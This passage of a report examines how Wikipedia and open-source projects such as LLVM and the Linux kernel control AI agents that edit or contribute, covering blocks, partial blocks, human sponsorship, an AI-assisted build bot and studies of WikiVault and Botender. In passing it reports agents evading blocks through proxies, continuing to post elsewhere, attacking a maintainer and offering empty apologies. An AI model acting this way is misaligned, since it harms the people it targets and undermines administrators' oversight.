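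Removing an approved bot's flag is a milder measure. The bot can keep editing, but its edits become visible in recent changes and some of the software's technical limits apply to it again. Editors can seek this by asking for the bot's approval to be re-examined. It might be a reasonable first step for an agent whose error rate has risen, while people check its recent work, but an agent that is damaging articles needs a block.

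Revoking an access token cuts off any program that uses it. If an agent leaks its token or somebody steals it, the operator can revoke the token and keep the account. Revocation is less reliable against an uncooperative operator, who may be able to issue a new token or log in with a password.

### What a block leaves open

An operator whose account or address is blocked can try another. HermeneuticMind, the second suspected agent of March 2026, was already using residential proxies when administrators blocked it. Wikipedia's blocking policy lets administrators block such proxies on sight, but it discourages long blocks on addresses that may soon belong to somebody else. Administrators can block a whole range of addresses, but this may also shut out people who have done nothing wrong.

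Human vandals were returning under new names and from new addresses long before agents did, and Wikipedia has procedures for dealing with them. Administrators can block each new account and restart the original block. Anyone may revert edits that violate a block and need not give a reason, though helpful edits can stay. Administrators can also quickly delete pages that a blocked user creates, as long as nobody else has made substantial edits to them. These procedures work equally well on an agent's edits once editors know where the edits came from.

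The rules also cover people who act for a blocked account. An editor who agreed to file TomWikiAssist's conduct complaint would have had to show that the complaint was productive and that they had their own reasons for making it.

Agents change the amount of work on each side, because one operator can run many agents without writing any of the edits. If an administrator needs five minutes to investigate and block an account, 200 accounts would take almost 17 hours, while an operator might be able to start 200 agents with a single command. The Foundation warns that groups of agents can attempt attacks on a scale that defenders find hard to manage.

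Editors may also find it harder to tell which accounts share an operator. They often recognise a returning vandal by a favourite subject or a turn of phrase. But agents built on the same model may write alike even if their operators are unconnected, and one operator can give each agent a different style. Editors could therefore link unrelated accounts and miss accounts run by the same operator.

So far there is little sign that agents' operators are going to this trouble on Wikipedia. HermeneuticMind stopped editing, and The Wikipedian mentions no second account for either agent. Many operators probably have no reason to persist, since they wanted to try something out or add a few articles and have no grudge against the site. A determined operator could be a serious problem, as determined human vandals already are, and the known cases don't show how much worse an agent would be.

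Blocks may do less to improve an agent's behaviour than a person's. Under the blocking policy, a block should prevent further damage and encourage better conduct, and administrators may lift it early if the user agrees to stop and seems to have learned from it. An agent can write a convincing apology in seconds without changing its behaviour. MJ Rathbun, for example, apologised to Shambaugh but left its attack online. According to TomWikiAssist's blog, Wikipedia's procedures assume someone "who persists across sessions", but an agent may begin its next session with no memory of a warning. Administrators should therefore look for a commitment from the operator, who can change the agent's instructions or take away a tool.

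Wikipedia's administrators also have no power over other websites, such as Moltbook, where TomWikiAssist posted after its block. Within Wikimedia, an administrator's block normally applies to only one wiki. Stewards, a small group of volunteers with powers across all the wikis, can lock an account so that nobody can log in to it on any of them, or block an address on nearly every public Wikimedia wiki. Shutting down the agent itself is up to its operator, or to a company whose model or computers it needs.

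### Stopping part of an agent's work

A full block can be more than the situation requires. If an approved agent repairs links well but posts confusing notices on discussion pages, blocking its account also ends the repairs. Under the blocking policy, it is preferable to switch off only the problem task if the agent's software allows it. Otherwise, an administrator can use a partial block, which English Wikipedia adopted after a discussion in December 2019.

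According to Wikipedia's essay on partial blocks, administrators can bar an account from up to ten named pages or from any number of namespaces. They can also stop it from uploading files, moving pages or sending email. Wikimedia Commons' *Partial blocks* lists blocking malfunctioning bots as a common use, since a bot's other tasks can continue.

A partial block bars an account from editing particular pages or namespaces, so it can stop the notices in this example without stopping the repairs. It couldn't separate two tasks that both edit articles, such as repairing links and correcting dates. If the operator gives each task its own account, administrators can block one account and leave the other alone.

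If an administrator blocks an account from a page and somebody then deletes the page, the account can create it again and edit it. A ban on creating pages would work better against an agent that keeps producing the same unsuitable article.

Until November 2026, a ban on creating pages covered the whole wiki. To keep an agent from creating articles, an administrator had to either stop it from creating discussion pages too or bar it from editing articles at all. The option to ban page creation by namespace, announced in Tech News (2026), lets administrators block only the creation of articles.

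This kind of ban would have been the wrong choice for TomWikiAssist, because the agent could have added the same kind of text to existing articles, where reviewers were less likely to notice it.

Stewards may not be able to block an agent from only certain namespaces across several wikis at once. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add namespace partial blocking to global blocks* is an open request for this feature. Without it, if an agent worked on 30 wikis and went wrong only on their discussion pages, administrators on each wiki would have to place their own partial block. Alternatively, a steward could lock the account, but that would also stop the agent's good work.

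Site owners would have more choices if AI companies made their agents easy to identify, as the Foundation has asked. A site could then let a company's agents read pages slowly but not edit, or direct those collecting large amounts of data to its database dumps. Its servers could enforce these choices without an administrator having to investigate each account.

An agent that is already doing things its company didn't intend might leave off its identifier. If the company sent all its agents' traffic through published network addresses, a site could still recognise the traffic and block all of it with one rule. That rule would also block agents that were only looking up an article to answer someone's question, so the site might prefer to block edits from those addresses and limit how fast the agents can read.

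## How have other shared systems adapted such rules to agents?

Blocking an agent deals with one account after it has caused trouble. Other shared systems have tried to set rules in advance for how agents may take part. Some of the clearest come from open-source software projects, where anyone can read the code and propose improvements.

These projects have an advantage over Wikipedia, where an edit to an article normally goes live as soon as somebody saves it. In an open-source project, a contributor usually proposes a change, which takes effect only when a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, merges it. An agent therefore can't normally change the program by itself, but it can waste the maintainers' time, and the projects' rules are largely meant to prevent that.

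### A person behind every change

LLVM is a collection of tools for building compilers, the programs that turn source code into code a computer can run. LLVM developed its policy on AI tools in *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* (Kleckner, 2026), a proposed change that closed on 16 January. According to the commit message, nuisance contributions made with language models had increased during 2025, and the project could no longer manage without a formal rule.

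The policy lets contributors use any tool, but they must review everything a language model produces before they ask anyone else to review it. The contributor counts as the author, is accountable for the whole change and should be able to answer questions about it. The policy bans agents that act in the project's spaces without a person's approval and automated reviewers that post comments nobody has checked.

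TomWikiAssist's operator could have applied to the Bot Approvals Group, whereas LLVM has no regular procedure for approving agents, though it will consider individual exceptions.

LLVM also forbids using AI to fix problems labelled "good first issue", because these problems exist to teach newcomers. (The task that led to the attack on matplotlib's maintainer had the same label.) Wikipedia's bot policy has no such rule, but a wiki could reserve some easy copyediting for new editors.

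A maintainer who thinks a change breaks the policy can paste in a standard reply asking the contributor to justify it. Maintainers can also label a change "extractive", which means that reviewing it would take more effort than the change is worth to the project. If the contributor doesn't improve it, moderators can lock the conversation. The maintainers don't have to prove that an AI wrote anything, so they avoid much of the detection problem that Wikipedia's editors face. But they do have to rely on their own judgement, since the policy acknowledges that there is no objective way to weigh effort against value. An earlier draft, *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, asked newcomers to add no more than 150 lines of code at a time, not counting tests. Its author called the number "completely arbitrary", and the current policy has no such limit.

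The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, already required a person to vouch for every change by adding a "Signed-off-by" line with their name, which certifies that they have the right to submit the code. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* page forbids agents to add this line, because only a human can legally certify this. The person who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code, check its licensing and take full responsibility for it.

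The Linux kernel's developers saw little need for new principles. Hansen (2026), in *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/generated-content.rst*, wrote that the kernel's guidelines on generated content contained "fundamentally no new or unique rules". Under the guidelines, contributors should understand their entire submission and be ready to answer reviewers. Tools that make trivial changes to existing content or help with menial tasks are exempt.

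Levin's *docs*, a proposed set of changes to the kernel's documentation, included a notice to AI coding assistants that they must read the rules before contributing. Like Wikipedia's "nobots" template, such a notice works only if the program finds and obeys it. A failure would matter less for the kernel than for Wikipedia, because maintainers can still reject a change that no person has signed.

### What the labels are for

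Wikipedia normally identifies a bot by its account. Under the open-source rules, contributors label individual changes instead, since the same person may write one change by hand and the next with a model. LLVM asks contributors to note substantial AI-generated content, for example with an "Assisted-by" line. According to the policy, the note is meant to help reviewers, not to track which parts of LLVM were generated.

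The disclosure rule in the *Tool-Generated Content Policy* of KiCad, a free program for designing circuit boards, covers code, design proposals, comments, problem reports and 3D models of components. Contributors should mention a tool even if it only found the problem they are fixing.

The kernel also uses an "Assisted-by" line, and at first contributors had to name the model in it. In July, Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, proposed shortening the line to "Assisted-by: LLM" because naming models gave companies free advertising and added little or no useful information. This makes sense if a person reviews every change, because the reviewer can judge the code itself, but it would make less sense on a wiki that had approved an agent after a trial with one particular model.

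Labels are an unreliable way to count AI contributions. In *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 23,237 proposed changes in 48 projects and found public signs of AI involvement in 1,945, or 8.4%. The database project ClickHouse accounted for 342 of these, more than two-thirds of its sampled changes. Some of the difference between projects may come from how often people disclose AI use, so Gao and colleagues treat the total as a minimum.

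### What a human sponsor costs

LLVM and the Linux kernel now largely rely on a human sponsor for each contribution instead of approving the program. This avoids several problems with approving an agent. The sponsor reads the agent's work before submitting it, so nobody has to predict what the agent will do, and a new model doesn't need a new trial. It also matters less that the agent might give a different answer another time, because the sponsor submits only the one they have read.

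Sponsorship takes a lot of the sponsor's time. Suppose the link-repair agent made 200 edits a day and a person needed three minutes to check each one. Checking every edit would take the sponsor ten hours a day, while checking a random sample of 20 would take one hour. If the agent supplied quotations that cut each check to a minute, the sponsor would still need more than three hours to check them all. Sponsorship therefore suits a modest number of substantial changes better than the repetitive work that most wiki bots do.

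A sponsored program might not count as a bot on Wikipedia, because a person would decide on each edit. It would be closer to an editing tool, and its user wouldn't need approval from the Bot Approvals Group. The March 2026 guideline would still apply to any article text it wrote.

Sponsorship also depends on people reading the changes. LLVM judges this by whether contributors can answer questions about their work, but someone who hasn't read a change can ask a model to write the answers, although the policy discourages passing reviewers' comments to a model. In an open-source project, a maintainer should still read the change before merging it, but overworked reviewers may not read it closely. On a wiki, the sponsor may be the only person who looks at an edit before readers see it.

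Alex, in a later *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy*, announced on behalf of LLVM's Project Council that the policy had broad support and that the council expected to refine it with experience. This is good evidence that the project wanted the rule, but no known before-and-after count shows whether it has reduced nuisance contributions.

### LLVM's exception for one bot

While LLVM was drafting its AI policy, a contributor, Kant (2025), suggested in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it* looking at how QEMU, a program that lets one kind of computer imitate another, handled exceptions. He described QEMU's AI policy as much stricter than LLVM's but noted that it had a section on exceptions. LLVM has since approved one exception, through a process much like the one for requesting a wiki bot.

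The build tool Bazel assembles software from its source files, using lists of which part depends on which. LLVM doesn't require contributors to keep its Bazel lists working, but Google relies on them, and its engineers were repairing them by hand several times a day. In *[RFC] AI-assisted Bazel Fixer Bot*, they proposed automating the repairs.

The proposed bot is an ordinary script that calls a language model only if a conventional tool can't fix the problem. When a change to LLVM breaks the Bazel build, the script first runs that tool, which adds missing dependencies. If the build is still broken, the script gives an AI agent the change that caused the failure and asks for a fix. It then tries to build the software with the suggested fix. If the build fails, the agent tries again, up to a fixed limit. If the build succeeds, the script opens a pull request, and a maintainer of the Bazel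 files reviews it and decides whether to merge it.

The engineers had already tried the AI part on the breakages from 1 November to 15 December 2025, and it fixed about 85% of them. More than 80% of its fixes were identical to the ones people had made, and some of the others included unnecessary but harmless additions. This resembles a wiki trial in which the bot saves no edits, except that reviewers could compare the results with a known answer. About 40% of the breakages needed only the conventional tool, so only the other 60% or so gave a reason to use AI.

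The bot could also check its fixes by building the software, a test with no close equivalent for wiki citations. Even this test was incomplete, because software with an unnecessary dependency still builds.

Google asked to give the bot access to LLVM's code on GitHub through a GitHub App, which gives a program its own identity and access tokens that expire within hours. The app would need permission to write to the project's contents and to open pull requests. GitHub didn't offer a narrower permission, so the app could write to any branch (a parallel version of the code), although the bot was supposed to use only branches with Google's prefix.

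The engineers addressed this concern by keeping the model away from GitHub. Ordinary code creates the branch and the pull request, and the model can change only files in the Bazel directory. The link-repair agent in the earlier example has similar protection. But Google's software enforces these limits, so LLVM has to trust Google to maintain them. One participant asked for the scripts and prompts to be public and for the process to reject changes outside the Bazel directory. The proposers replied that the tooling already restricted the model to that directory and that they were open to publishing the scripts.

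Other participants objected to letting the bot submit anything. They suggested that it prepare the fix and a person open the pull request, which would comply with the policy without an exception. A supporter replied that copying the fix by hand would add work without adding much review. Another argued that letting the bot submit its own work gave a more accurate record, because people could see what the bot had written and what a reviewer had changed. This is a good point, and it also applies to wikis. If an editor publishes an agent's work under their own name, the page history doesn't show what the editor changed before publishing it.

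The proposers reported that a few people at Google had done more than 85% of the reviews on recent Bazel changes, so the extra reviewing would fall mainly on the company that wanted the bot. But much of the human check might depend on a single reviewer, because one person gave 53 of the 125 approvals on the proposers' list.

The LLVM Project Council approved an AI-assisted bot that fixes Bazel builds (*[RFC] AI-assisted Bazel Fixer Bot*) because a person would still review each pull request and the reviewers accepted responsibility for them. The council said the decision set no precedent. Kleckner (2026) closed the pull request for the written exception, *Add exception to AI tool policy for Bazel build fixer*, on 5 March.

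Like Wikipedia, this arrangement requires approval for a defined task, but it moves responsibility from the operator to the reviewers. It works well when the people who want a bot also maintain the pages it will edit, but would work badly if a different group had to read the edits. A WikiProject could similarly offer to review every edit an agent proposed for its own articles. The test on old breakages is still the best evidence that the Bazel bot is useful, because no published count of its fixes since approval is known.

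### A file of rules for agents and reviewers

Gao and colleagues propose that projects put their rules for AI contributions in a file called an Agent Governance Manifest. The file has two versions, a document for people and structured data for software. It sorts parts of a project by risk. In their example, documentation is low risk, tests are medium, the main program logic is high, and login code is critical.

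Riskier changes need more evidence. The contributor's agent drafts a package that lists the affected files, the tests it ran, and any known limitations or missing evidence. The contributor checks the package and, for riskier changes, formally accepts responsibility. Another program can help maintainers find gaps, but a maintainer makes the final decision. Contributors don't have to submit their prompts or the model's reasoning, which seems a small loss, since the reasoning may not match what produced the change.

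Like Wikipedia's system, the manifest uses scope, but it sets requirements for each kind of change instead of approving each program. A wiki could require little evidence when an agent repairs a link in an article about a village, and an exact quotation when it changes a biography of a living person.

The researchers first checked 50 GitHub projects, chosen for variety, to see whether any already had something similar to their proposal. Twenty-nine had instruction files for agents, but these mainly explained how to build and test the software. Only two specified what evidence an AI-made or high-risk change needed, and five classified contributions by risk. None had a single arrangement covering risk, evidence, responsibility and review. The researchers defined that standard themselves, and it closely matches their proposal, so a project could fail it and still review AI contributions well.

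They then asked 15 people, each working with an AI agent, to review five prepared changes. Participants received the manifest's materials for some changes and ordinary materials for the others. They identified the correct risk level in 37 of 38 reviews with the manifest's materials and in 15 of 37 with the ordinary ones. They also rated the manifest's materials more helpful, at 6.14 out of 7, compared with 3.27 for the ordinary materials.

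The difference in risk levels is less impressive than it looks, because the manifest's materials included a summary of the risk, while the ordinary materials often left reviewers to guess how the project would classify a change. The result shows that reviewers can use a label when they have one, but not that they would find more bugs.

In a second test, another 15 people used agents to prepare 45 evidence packages. All 45 had the correct risk level, review status and confirmation, and 41 also passed a strict format check. The other four had small omissions, such as a missing test-result field. These were exercises, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't test the manifest on live projects or measure its effect on maintainers' workload. They also say that stopping people who ignore the rules or invent evidence would take stronger controls.

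### WikiVault on Korean Wikipedia

Korean Wikipedia has tried something close to human sponsorship. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) examines WikiVault, a tool that editors there have used since May 2025, mainly to translate articles from English. WikiVault finds the Korean equivalents of links and templates, and a language model translates the text. The editor sees the English and Korean versions side by side, makes any changes and publishes the result. WikiVault can also draft new articles from web sources, but this accounted for only about 1% of its use.

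A Korean Wikipedia editor developed WikiVault with money and support from Wikimedia Korea, a local association. It is a tool rather than an agent that edits unattended, and it didn't go through bot approval. It is a gadget, an optional addition to the site's editing software, and gadgets don't need the community's approval in advance. The people involved chose not to announce it during development because they expected a long argument about AI before anyone had tried it.

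They did include some safeguards. Editors have to switch the tool on in their preferences, a hurdle meant to prevent a sudden flood of articles. A notice tells them to review every translation. The software also tags each edit, so other people can find WikiVault's work even though it appears under many different accounts. (Editors can get around the tag, but most use remained visible.)

Only 55 editors used WikiVault in roughly its first ten months, and nearly 80% of them had made more than 1,000 edits before trying it. They used it to create 7,607 articles, an average of 138 per editor and 11.1% of all new articles on Korean Wikipedia. WikiVault edits made up less than 1% of edits but supplied 27% of the text that editors added. A limit on the number of edits would have missed most of this growth.

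Editors didn't review translations as fast as they published them. An administrator told the researchers that 3,366 articles remained in the category for unreviewed translations. One editor compared each translation with the English article and with Google Translate's version, while another usually published immediately and planned to check the translation later. A person chose to publish in both cases, but only the first editor had reviewed the translation in LLVM's sense.

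Editors created a separate category for unreviewed WikiVault articles and formed a team to work through them. When the backlog persisted, they discussed limiting the tool itself, and on 23 February 2026 the community introduced a daily limit on each person's use. A user of the tool had proposed the limit, partly out of fear that someone would otherwise propose banning AI altogether.

The study's data end on the day the limit began, so they can't show whether it reduced the backlog. The researchers also didn't check whether the articles were accurate. New WikiVault articles were 13.6 percentage points more likely than similar new articles to lose some text in the week they were created, but after 12 weeks they were still about 65% longer. The early deletions could mean that the translations contained many mistakes, or that editors published first and tidied up afterwards. The researchers interviewed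 only people who had used WikiVault, and one researcher belongs to Wikimedia Korea.

WikiVault also carried over English Wikipedia's choices about what to include and how to describe it, an effect nobody could see by checking one translation at a time. The same administrator had noticed more editors treating English Wikipedia's style as the correct one, and others worried that the Korean edition would become a copy. Editors responded by organising an event to write about local subjects.

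Sponsorship has no obvious way to deal with this kind of problem, because each sponsor answers for one article and the problem comes from thousands of them together. A request for approval at least lets people discuss the whole job before it begins. But an early discussion might have ended in a ban, and the community would then have learned much less about what the tool could do.

### Testing a bot's instructions together

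On Wikipedia, the operator writes the bot and other editors comment on the request to run it. In *Botender*, Kuo, Seering and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets members of chat communities write a bot's instructions themselves, and tested it on Discord.

Each Botender task has a trigger, which describes when the bot should act, and an action, which describes what it should do. For example, the trigger might be an advertisement in the wrong channel, and the action might be a reply pointing to the right one. Any member with permission can propose a new task or a change to an existing one.

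Botender then generates messages that might expose problems with the bot and shows how the bot would answer them. A language model looks for vague phrases in the instructions, such as "inappropriate language", which people may understand differently. It also looks for wording that is too narrow, such as a list of banned words that ignores context, and for ways the bot might harm the community, such as discouraging people from taking part. For each weakness, the system writes a test message, runs the bot on it and checks whether the answer shows the problem.

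Botender lets members vote on whether the bot's answers are good and save the cases for later. When someone rewrites the bot's instructions, Botender reruns all the saved cases, which helps people notice if the new wording has brought back an old fault. A change normally needs three votes in favour before anyone can deploy it, and members must give an opinion on at least one saved case before they vote.

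These cases are better than a random sample of trial edits for finding out whether people agree on what the bot should do. For example, a test case about an editor who preferred to type their own name might have started the argument over HagermanBot before the bot ran. But the cases can't be used to estimate how often the bot will be wrong, because the system picks difficult ones on purpose.

An operator could also rerun the saved cases after any change to an agent's instructions, even a small one, and when the vendor replaces the model. Wikipedia's current rules don't settle what to do in either situation. One run of each case wouldn't be enough, because an agent that handled a case correctly nine times in ten would pass a single run 90% of the time and five runs in a row 59% of the time.

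In an initial study, participants found Botender's cases more useful than standard test cases for improving a bot and revealing disagreements. Kuo and colleagues then ran the system on six Discord servers for five days. The communities used it to adapt bots to their own needs, which shows that people without programming skills can help design a bot. Five days is too short to show whether the bots caused fewer problems afterwards. The version they tested also handled only one message at a time, so a bad answer was easier to ignore than a bad edit to an article.

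### Which of these rules have worked?

The table lists adoption and results separately, since a project can adopt a rule just because its members like it, and a tool can do well in a test without anyone using it.

| System | What it does with Wikipedia's controls | Evidence of adoption | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLVM | Replaces approval of the program with a human sponsor | Current policy, with one exception | No count of nuisance contributions known |
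| Linux kernel | Uses its existing sign-off rule to make a person responsible | Part of the official documentation | None known |
| Bazel bot | Keeps approval for one task, with reviewers responsible | Approved by LLVM's council | Fixed about 85% of past breakages in a test |
| Governance manifest | Replaces approval of each program with requirements based on risk | No use by live projects known | Better recognition of risk levels in exercises |
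| WikiVault | Drops prior approval and adds tags, then a daily limit | 55 editors in about ten months | Much more text, but a review backlog and no check of accuracy |
| Botender | Changes the trial to difficult cases and a vote | Six servers for five days | Participants found the cases useful |

Some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. LLVM's maintainers could count how many changes they label "extractive" each month, though a fall might only mean that they had stopped using the label. Korean Wikipedia is in a better position, because its software tags the edits and its editors keep a list of translations awaiting review. Comparing the list's length before and after the limit began on 23 February 2026 would show whether the backlog shrank. Someone would also have to check a sample of the articles that left the list, since editors can mark translations as reviewed without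 reading them.
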